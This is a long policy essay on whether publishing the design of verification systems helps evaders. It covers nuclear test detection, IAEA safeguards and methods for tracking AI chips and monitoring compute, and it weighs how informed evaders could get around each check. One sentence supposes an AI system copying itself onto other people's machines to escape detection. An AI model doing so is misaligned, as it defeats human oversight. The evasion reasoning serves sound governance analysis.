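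A state might hide a larger explosion from seismographs by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves sent into the surrounding rock. Scientists have publicly discussed this method, called decoupling, since 1959. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, says that decoupling makes detection and measurement by the network much less reliable.

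In February 2026 the United States accused China of doing this on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged test took place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. China responded by urging the United States to recommit to the moratorium on testing.

On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said its network had not detected any event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later it said the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the size the network can identify, and Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said that "with this data alone" nobody could assess the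 cause with confidence, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

Satellite images didn't settle the question either. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no significant change around the northern tunnels of the Chinese test site between 26 March and 25 June 2020. But China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without leaving any sign on the surface.

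If the accusation is true, a determined state got an explosion past an open detector for more than five years, as far as the public knew. If it is false, the detector's data still couldn't clear China. Either way, the open network was useful because it gave everyone the same record to argue about, instead of only one government's word against another's.

### What the list gives away

Publishing the network's design can help a state hide a test. The state can use the list of stations to see which are closest, and the published threshold to estimate how small an unmuffled test would have to be to escape detection.

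But much of this would be hard to keep secret. A seismic station needs a building, power and a host government, and anyone can learn from earthquake records how well instruments in a region pick up small tremors. The idea of muffling was public almost four decades before the negotiators drew up the list. The list is also little help with the riskiest part of the plan, which is judging in advance how much a particular cavity will weaken the waves and whether radioactive gas will escape, since a full rehearsal would itself be a nuclear test.

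So publishing the list probably weakens the network only slightly. The network would detect a large unmuffled test whether or not the state had read the list, and would probably miss a very small one either way. The list is most useful to a state planning a test near the detection threshold, where knowing about one distant or broken station might let it escape detection. This judgement is based on how the network works, since nobody has compared evaders who had the list with evaders who did not.

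Several governments also run their own detection systems and don't publish everything about them. The US Air Force has a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. The treaty allows this, and once it is in force, a state will be able to use findings from its own systems when requesting an on-site inspection. A state that has planned carefully around the 321 public stations can't be sure that it has also avoided the national systems.

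The drawback of a secret system is that other governments can't examine its findings. PISM noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American accusation. If an accuser had better evidence than two faint tremors, it would have to choose between protecting its source and persuading everyone else.

### Judging states one by one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same choice when it began to use more outside information about the countries it inspects. It verifies that states without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. According to *IAEA Safeguards* by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, the agency's inspectors used to apply the same criteria to every facility of a given type, and in 1991 the agency gave these criteria to its member states so they could judge whether the inspections were credible.

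The criteria even included the equivalent of alarm settings, in the form of time limits and target probabilities for detecting a diversion. Inspections had to be frequent enough to detect a diversion within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, within three months for spent reactor fuel, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The target probability of detection was 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives these figures.

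In 1991 the world discovered that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on the material and sites that states declared, and had not looked for undeclared activities elsewhere. Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer for 28 years, recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that Hans Blix, then head of the agency, compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it was easier to look there.

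Keeping the criteria secret would not have fixed this, because inspectors would still have gone to the declared sites. An AI authority that checked only registered data centres would make the same mistake.

The IAEA therefore began to look at each country as a whole and adjust its inspections to fit, an approach it has called the State-level concept since 2004. Inspectors first work out every technically plausible route by which the country could get material for a bomb. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a country with a declared uranium plant and a declared research reactor. It could divert some uranium, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor, and extract plutonium from them at a hidden site. The agency sets an objective for detecting each step, then chooses inspections and other checks to meet it.

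Tailored approaches also save money. In 2014 the 53 countries that had them held 75 per cent of the nuclear material under inspection but accounted for about half of the inspection budget. Another 55 countries, which had accepted only the basic inspection agreement, held 2 per cent of the material and accounted for more than 20 per cent of the budget.

### Why Russia objected

The IAEA planned to extend the approach to every country, and in 2012 Russia objected strongly. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) also named Argentina and Brazil among the states in dispute with the agency. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012) reported that Russia had asked for a list of the factors the agency would use to judge each country. Russia also wanted the agency's governing board to approve the concept, and complained of double standards. The agency had treated Iran harshly for hiding nuclear work but in 2005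 had not found South Korea in breach for failing to report that it had enriched uranium with a laser.

The Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov explained the objections at a conference in October 2014. He said the old criteria treated all countries with the same obligations alike, whatever their alliances or political systems. He argued that deciding country by country left more room for political bias, especially if the decisions relied on accusations from other governments. He also warned that intelligence services might plant false claims or use the IAEA to check their own information. In Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), he asks the agency to disclose the source of any information it uses from outside its own inspections, and to defend that information openly before the board.

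Some of this was clearly political. Most of the people Hibbs asked in 2012 thought Russia's real complaint was about its relations with the West. Rockwood found Russia's objections particularly surprising because Russia, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, was not subject to the kind of agreement in question. But she also noticed that delegates distrusted the agency's staff partly because they thought the staff were not open, and some suggested that the staff were making decisions "behind closed doors".

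Berdennikov's demand goes too far for an authority that depends on tips. If the agency had to name the source of every report, people and governments with something to lose would stop reporting. Hibbs (2014) pointed out in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia had also given the agency information about other countries. In the early 1990s Russia passed on details of South Africa's nuclear weapons work, and in 2002 it supported the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its programme.

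Secret tips also help inspectors find what a state hasn't declared. Baker explains that the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, combines them with its own limited information, and investigates suspicious sites. Inspectors can show the accused state what they found at the site, so the accusation doesn't have to be secret even if the tip is.

### What the agency published

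The agency answered its critics with an 11-page report in 2013 and a much longer document in 2014. The second document was for member states only, though a law blog soon posted it online. It listed six factors the agency would consider, including the technical capabilities of a country's nuclear industry, how well the country cooperates, and the agency's past experience there. The agency also said that reports from other governments, organisations or individuals made up a very small part of its information, and that some had proved not to be credible. It said it always began by asking the country concerned for an explanation.

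Berdennikov called this document a significant step but found some of the factors subjective. For instance, the agency's staff judge how well a country cooperates based on their own opinion.

The IAEA now estimates how long a country would need to complete each route to a bomb, according to its public report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Routes of two years or less count as near term, two to five years as medium term, and five or more as long term. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more thoroughly. By mid-2025 it had used this method to develop or update its safeguards approaches for 45 countries.

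| Part of the method | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| General procedure, including the time categories | Anyone |
| Approach chosen for one country | Agency staff, who discuss the relevant parts with that country |
| Yearly plan of inspections and other checks | Agency staff |
| Tips and other confidential information | Staff who need it for their work |
| Yearly conclusions | Anyone |

The published procedure gives a state little to exploit. To get fewer inspections, the state would have to become less able to make a bomb, which is what the agency wants, or hide some of its ability and risk being found out. The agency is more secretive about details that would help a state plan around the checks, such as the year's schedule.

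Hibbs and colleagues, a group of American and Russian experts, think the agency could safely publish more. The agency hasn't explained in detail how its staff evaluate each country and avoid bias, and the group doesn't consider these internal procedures particularly sensitive. The group also wants to know how the agency measures its success at finding undeclared activities. The 2014 document describes the effort required to find them only in general terms.

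Openness seems to have made the concept more acceptable. The argument in the agency's governing bodies ended in 2015 with a resolution telling the agency to apply the concept within existing agreements and in consultation with each country. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, two of the critics in 2012, later helped develop the standard estimates of how quickly a country could build a secret facility. But the agency also promised not to claim new powers, which may have mattered as much as its explanations.

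Its inspectors have meanwhile become less predictable. The 2014 document reports that more random inspections increased coverage and deterrence at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. Some operators also submit "mailbox" declarations, in which they record what they are doing before they know whether an inspector will come. Making a data centre commit to its records before the draw would work the same way.

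Baker's review of nuclear agreements found no known major failure by the strongest widely used systems, including the IAEA's where states have accepted its broader inspection powers. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That is a small number of cases, and a violation that stayed secret would not be among them. Still, the record makes it hard to argue that publishing an inspection system's main features ruins it.

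### The H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted to require tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked the company for supporting documents.

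Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should never have hidden shutdown functions, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

China published no evidence that the H20 contained such a function, but its officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The suspicion may have been partly a pretext, since China also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. It was still believable, because American lawmakers had proposed tracking, and within weeks the news broke about the hidden trackers in server shipments. Those trackers weren't part of the chips, so they didn't contradict Nvidia's statement, but they might still worry a Chinese data-centre owner.

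The case also shows how an inspector's secrets can threaten those of the inspected party. If a chip might contain a hidden function, its owner can't tell whether the function reports only the chip's location or also copies the model running on it. Nvidia could deny that the function existed, but a denial from a company under American law was unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government. An authority that uses hidden devices would likewise make even its true denials less believable.

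Publishing the design, as the flexHEG proposal recommends, would let Chinese engineers check what a chip can do, as long as they could also check that the chips they received matched the design. This might not persuade China to accept the chips, because China objected to the idea of foreign tracking and shutdown functions, which would be just as unwelcome if an American law openly required them only in chips for export. Unlike the export rules, a global agreement could offer China the same device in American data centres and a say in how it works.

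## Which AI detection methods survive publication

How well a detection method survives publication depends on what an evader who knows everything about it must still do to escape. The evader may have to defeat a physical limit such as the speed of light, guess a random draw, or keep a large number of people quiet. Sometimes it only has to change a habit, such as where it buys its electricity. Methods that rely on physics or chance should therefore survive publication best, and methods that rely on the evader's habits worst. This is mostly true of the methods proposed for AI, but few of them depend on only one of these things. For example, a location check that uses the speed of light also needs a secret key.

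### Timing a signal

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a server in a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the signal travelled only through fibre, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, but the authority can't rely on this smaller limit because it can't be sure of the route, and radio links are faster than fibre.

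An evader can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't remove the delay caused by distance. The authority should therefore ask owners to prove that their chips are near a permitted place, because a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far from a forbidden one. If a company says its chips are in Singapore, the authority can require each chip to reply to a server there within 2 milliseconds, which is possible only if the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, and knowing the procedure wouldn't help the company make it reply in time.

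Researchers have developed such checks in public. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes two checks that confirm a computer is inside a given region by timing signals from trusted servers, and explains which attacks they should withstand.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares timing with more familiar ways to locate a device. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but someone can fake the satellite signals for about $200, and reception may be unreliable inside a data centre. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are also fairly precise but easy to fool. Timing is much less precise, with an error of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but harder to fake. IAPS estimates that a simple system for spotting smuggled chips would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

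A verifier can get a more precise location from the same signals by assuming typical internet speeds, but this method works less well once it is published. Internet traffic is usually much slower than light in fibre because of detours and congestion, so a verifier might assume that it covers only 100 kilometres in a millisecond, and conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip is within 500 kilometres. But an owner with a direct private cable could reply just as quickly from 900 kilometres away. IAPS warns that "dark fibre", cable that doesn't carry ordinary public traffic, could give evaders faster connections than a verifier expects. An authority that publishes its method should therefore rely on the speed of light and put its servers close to the permitted sites. It also has to allow for the time a chip takes to sign the number, since each millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible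 distance.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Checks with that accuracy can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

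### The key inside the chip

A quick reply proves that the device that signed it is nearby, but not that the device is an AI chip. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore could use it to sign replies, making the chip appear to be in Singapore. The method therefore depends on how well the chips protect their keys.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel accept that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying chips instead by measurable differences between them, called hardware fingerprints. In small tests, their method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips it had measured before. This suits an authority that wants to publish its methods, because it doesn't rely on a key that someone could steal. But recognising a genuine chip is easier than rejecting a deliberate imitation,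 so the authority would first need to know whether an evader could record one chip's fingerprint and reproduce it on another machine.

A chip can also fail to reply. Its owner may say, often truthfully, that it is broken, in storage or switched off. IAPS suggests that regulators should investigate chips that stop reporting, and that a central register of chips would make large-scale deception much harder.

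Timing checks are therefore mainly useful for deciding where to inspect. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau has no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would at least identify those that smugglers have very probably not touched. Suppose 1,000 foreign sites hold exported chips, and 20 of them have secretly sent theirs elsewhere. Fifty random visits would find one of the 20 on average. If 900 sites pass the timing check, all of them honest, the 20 cheats are among the other 100, and fifty random visits there would find ten on average. These odds stay the same when the cheats know how the check works, as long as the keys are safe.

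Even a perfect location check doesn't show what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale, because they are inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. The first objection is more serious for a global authority, which would care more about what chips compute than which country they are in.

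### Five ways to locate a chip

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*: physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and signal timing. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The security criterion is similar to the question of whether a method still works after it is published. In a video inspection, for instance, the owner holds the camera, so an owner who knows what the inspector wants to see has a good chance of showing it.

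The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. In every scenario, signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This strongly supports using timing as the routine check, but the result comes from a model, and real smugglers may respond in ways the model doesn't include. Cost per detected chip also leaves out some of what an inspector can learn on a visit, such as whether someone has tampered with the equipment.

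CSET warns, however, that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and that they would help mainly by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks that the extra expense could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also wants one body to track where every chip should be, even after resale, and a certified third party to run the timing servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Choosing who runs the servers would be even more delicate for a global authority, because a government that controlled them could falsely accuse a rival or clear a friend.

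A global authority would need these checks to be very effective, because smuggling happens on such a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise says American enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. If the authority stopped 95 per cent of 450,000 chips, about 22,500 would still get through, roughly 1,400 times the proposed limit of sixteen H100s.

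### Location checks in law and in use

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, company statements, or signal timing. Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips.

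Publication would affect the three options very differently. Signal timing relies on physics and a key, whereas a company's statement relies on its honesty. The inspections have another problem. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version of the act that a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits without saying that they should be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, because fixed dates would give owners time to move chips.

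The bill would allow smuggling to be detected without stopping the chips from working. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require anything that would hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism."

By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support on 3 December for adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three export-control bills, and that Congress was expected to release the text within days. The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills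 under consideration in November, so it is probably in the package.

Nvidia is introducing its own location check without waiting for Congress. On 30 November it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It already monitors more than 100,000 chips, though Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the chips are still there. Three days after the announcement, its chief executive told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement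 of Jensen Huang*).

Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence as open source, so smugglers can study it. If Nvidia reported each year how many missing chips the software had helped find, outsiders could see whether it became less effective as smugglers learned how it worked. Those reports could eventually provide some of the evidence the debate about publication lacks.

### Security features built into the chip

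Once the authority knows where the chips are, it has to find out what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance alone, and with several in use, verification could continue if one failed.

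The paper draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so its conclusions don't apply to someone with twenty H100s in an office. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. They expect that the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

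Many chips already have some of the necessary security features. With secure boot, a chip won't start unless its software carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, a chip keeps the data it is working on in an area that other software on the machine can't read, and can sign a statement about what it is running. A verifier could use these features to make each chip keep a reliable log of its work.

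An authority could publish this entire design, and Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop open designs that outsiders have examined thoroughly. Only the signing keys have to stay secret. An evader who knew the design would still have to extract a key, find a flaw in the chip, or get a supplier to plant one. Publication makes flaws easier to find, but a state with thousands of the chips can look for them without the published design.

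On-chip features are common because they protect a chip's owner from hackers. In an AI agreement, the owner may be the one cheating, with the chip in its own building and years to tamper with it, and existing designs may not withstand that. If a design turns out to be insecure, the owner may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues write that on-chip features could eventually leave the least room for error of all the layers, but they also call the security challenges severe.

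### Taps on the network

Network taps work because chips that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, which an evader can reduce but not eliminate. A tap outside a server can't record a job that stays inside it, but an ordinary H100 server holds only eight chips, so anyone who wants to train on many more has to use the network.

The authority can publish the tap's design and analysis software while keeping secret the device's keys and the choice of which records to check. An evader could learn from the software what the analysis looks for, and the analysis is the least mature part of the method. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet solved the problem of proving from the traffic that a group of chips did only what its operator declared. Until somebody does, an evader could try to make forbidden work look like the declared work, and could practise on a public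 copy of the software.

Engineers can add some kinds of tap to existing data centres, which makes these taps attractive for chips with poor built-in security. The strongest versions, such as flexHEG, need new hardware right next to the chip.

### Power meters and repeated work

A sensor on the power supply measures electricity use, which an evader can't avoid because chips need power to compute. Ten thousand H100s running at full power draw about 7 megawatts. If the declared jobs account for only 5.5 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 1.5.

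Publication helps evaders most here by revealing the margin of error. If the meters and the calculation together are accurate to within 2 per cent, an evader knows it can probably hide 140 kilowatts, or 200 chips. This is a small share of the data centre but more than twelve times the sixteen-chip limit. The authority could keep the margin secret, but an evader with the same meters and chips could estimate it in its own laboratory.

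An operator can also exaggerate how much computing its declared jobs needed and use the difference for something else. To catch this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the jobs could have run and how much power they should have used. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Progress on it would make the method more accurate and safer to publish, because an operator who knew the method would have less room to exaggerate.

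Some of this work is now under way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check that compares the electric current a chip draws with a reference, both when the reference is complete and when it is incomplete or corrupt. It also examines whether the check stays reliable over time and how often it raises an alarm. An authority would need to know both before accusing anyone based on a meter reading.

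The verifier can check declared jobs by rerunning a random sample after the operator has committed to its records. Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences unless it can make every run identical, and an evader who knows the tolerance knows how far a false record can differ from the rerun without being caught. Baker and colleagues describe ways to control these differences when a finished model is answering requests. They also say researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

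Repeating declared jobs and metering power work much better together than separately. Repeating a job doesn't show whether the chips also did something else. A power meter can help detect that extra work, but it can't show whether the declared jobs were real. An evader facing both checks would have to invent harmless jobs that produce the right results when repeated and account for the power that the forbidden work used.

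### Visits and views from above

Physical inspections are the most mature way to check AI chips, since inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and look for broken seals without any new technology. An evader who knows how inspections work still has to guess when one will happen, or clear the site after the inspectors announce themselves.

An evader needs more notice to clear a large site than a small one. Nobody can remove several thousand servers in an afternoon, so even a day's warning would do little to hide a large data centre. But two people could carry out two servers with eight H100s each and drive away. If the list of sites drawn for inspection leaked, inspections of small sites would be almost useless.

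Satellite images and energy records help find undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because the images are less robust. The physical basis of the method is sound, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which must be released. But an evader can make the electricity use and heat look less suspicious, as with the chips beside the aluminium smelter.

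Publication therefore matters more for small sites than for large ones. A hundred thousand H100s need about 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes, and few other businesses would plausibly need that much. Split among 1,000 buildings, the same chips need 70 kilowatts in each, less than many supermarkets use. An evader who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it by spreading the chips out, but connections between buildings are slower than those inside one, and more people will know about the operation.

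### The people who know

Whistleblowing works better when it is publicised, because nobody can report a violation to an office they have never heard of. The authority should therefore publicise the office, the legal protection and any reward as widely as possible. It only has to hide who has reported and what they said.

The formula for how long the authority can keep its own secrets also applies to evaders' secrets. Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If a well-known reward raises each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 78 per cent.

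These chances are not really independent. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families, and one frightening example may silence everyone at once. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. The number of accomplices may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. If only ten people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the violation, the chance of any report is less than 10 per cent. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's machines might have no human accomplices at all.

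Interviews test whether data centre staff can keep a false story consistent. Inspectors might ask ten engineers separately what the chips were doing in March, who was on duty and what went wrong that month. Knowing that inspectors compare answers doesn't help the engineers much, because they still can't prepare for every question. But if the authority published the questions, the engineers could rehearse matching answers. The authority should publish the interview rules and interviewees' rights, but keep secret the questions, the choice of interviewees and what the interviewers already know.

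Baker and colleagues describe interviews as simple and well precedented, but they raise the same doubt about how well interviews work against good liars. Better lie-detection technology might help reveal whether an engineer is hiding a training run, but governments could also abuse it to find out whether citizens are hiding their political opinions.

National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking to look for almost any kind of violation without anyone's permission. Publication would damage these methods most, because a government that learned of them could silence an informant or stop using a compromised network. The authority can publish that it accepts tips and how it checks them, but the agencies will want to keep nearly everything else secret. Baker and colleagues note that such evidence is also harder for outsiders to verify.

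### Patterns in trade and usage records

A computer program can look for suspicious patterns in customs records, company registers or the activity of rented chips. It might flag a new company that suddenly imports a lot of servers, or a customer whose chips run at full power for weeks. The authority needs no access to a data centre for this and could start soon with existing records.

It is also the easiest method for evaders to game, because it depends almost entirely on their habits. A smuggler who knows the pattern can place smaller orders, wait longer between them or buy through a company with a longer history. None of these changes makes the smuggled chips less useful. This is close to the worst case under Cofone and Strandburg's proposed test for gaming, because the pattern is only loosely connected to the violation and is easy to change.

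The authority could publish the kinds of records it uses and how often the program wrongly flags someone, but not the patterns it looks for. Even so, it should expect smugglers to learn some of those patterns from other people's arrests. It could keep looking for new ones, though each would probably work only for a while.

Some disguises slow an evader more than others. If making a forbidden training run look like an ordinary chatbot service halves its speed, a three-month run takes six months. With random inspections that have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering the run, the extra time raises the chance of catching it from 27 to 47 per cent. Publishing the usage pattern that inspectors look for may therefore help other detection methods while weakening this one, provided that the disguise does slow the evader down.

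The authority can also make better use of trade records by checking totals. If factories have made 1,000,000 chips and owners can account for only 970,000, 30,000 are missing, no matter who ordered them or under what name. To avoid detection, an evader would have to falsify the factory's count or the register, or get chips from a factory that nobody watches. This is much harder than changing the size of an order, so the authority could publish the calculation with little risk.

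### The methods side by side

The entries in the last column are based mainly on how each method works, because few trials have compared informed and uninformed evaders. The entries also depend on the authority keeping the items in the third column secret.

| Method | What the authority can publish | What must stay secret | Effect of publication on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | The procedure, server locations and time limits | Each chip's key | Very small |
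| On-chip security features | The design of the chip and its software | Signing keys | Small against states; possibly helpful if reviewers find flaws before manufacture |
| Network taps | The device and the analysis software | Keys and the draw | Small for the device; larger for the analysis while it is immature |
| Power and other sensors | The sensors and the calculation | Keys that sign the readings | Moderate, because evaders learn the margin of error |
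| Re-running sampled workloads | The whole checking procedure | The draw, until the operator has committed to its records | Small, if the tolerance is tight |
| Physical inspections | The procedure and the share of sites visited | Dates and chosen sites | Very small |
| Satellite and energy data | The kinds of data used | Sites under watch, alarm settings and how the signs are combined | Small for very large sites; large for small ones |
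| Whistleblower programmes | The reporting office, protections and rewards | Who reported, and what they said | Increases detection |
| Interviews | The rules and people's rights | Questions, choice of people and what interviewers already know | Small |
| National intelligence | That the authority accepts tips, and how it checks them | Sources and methods | Small for the general fact; severe if sources become known |
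| Patterns in trade or usage data | The kinds of records used, false-alarm rates and checks on totals | The patterns and alarm settings | Large if the patterns become known |
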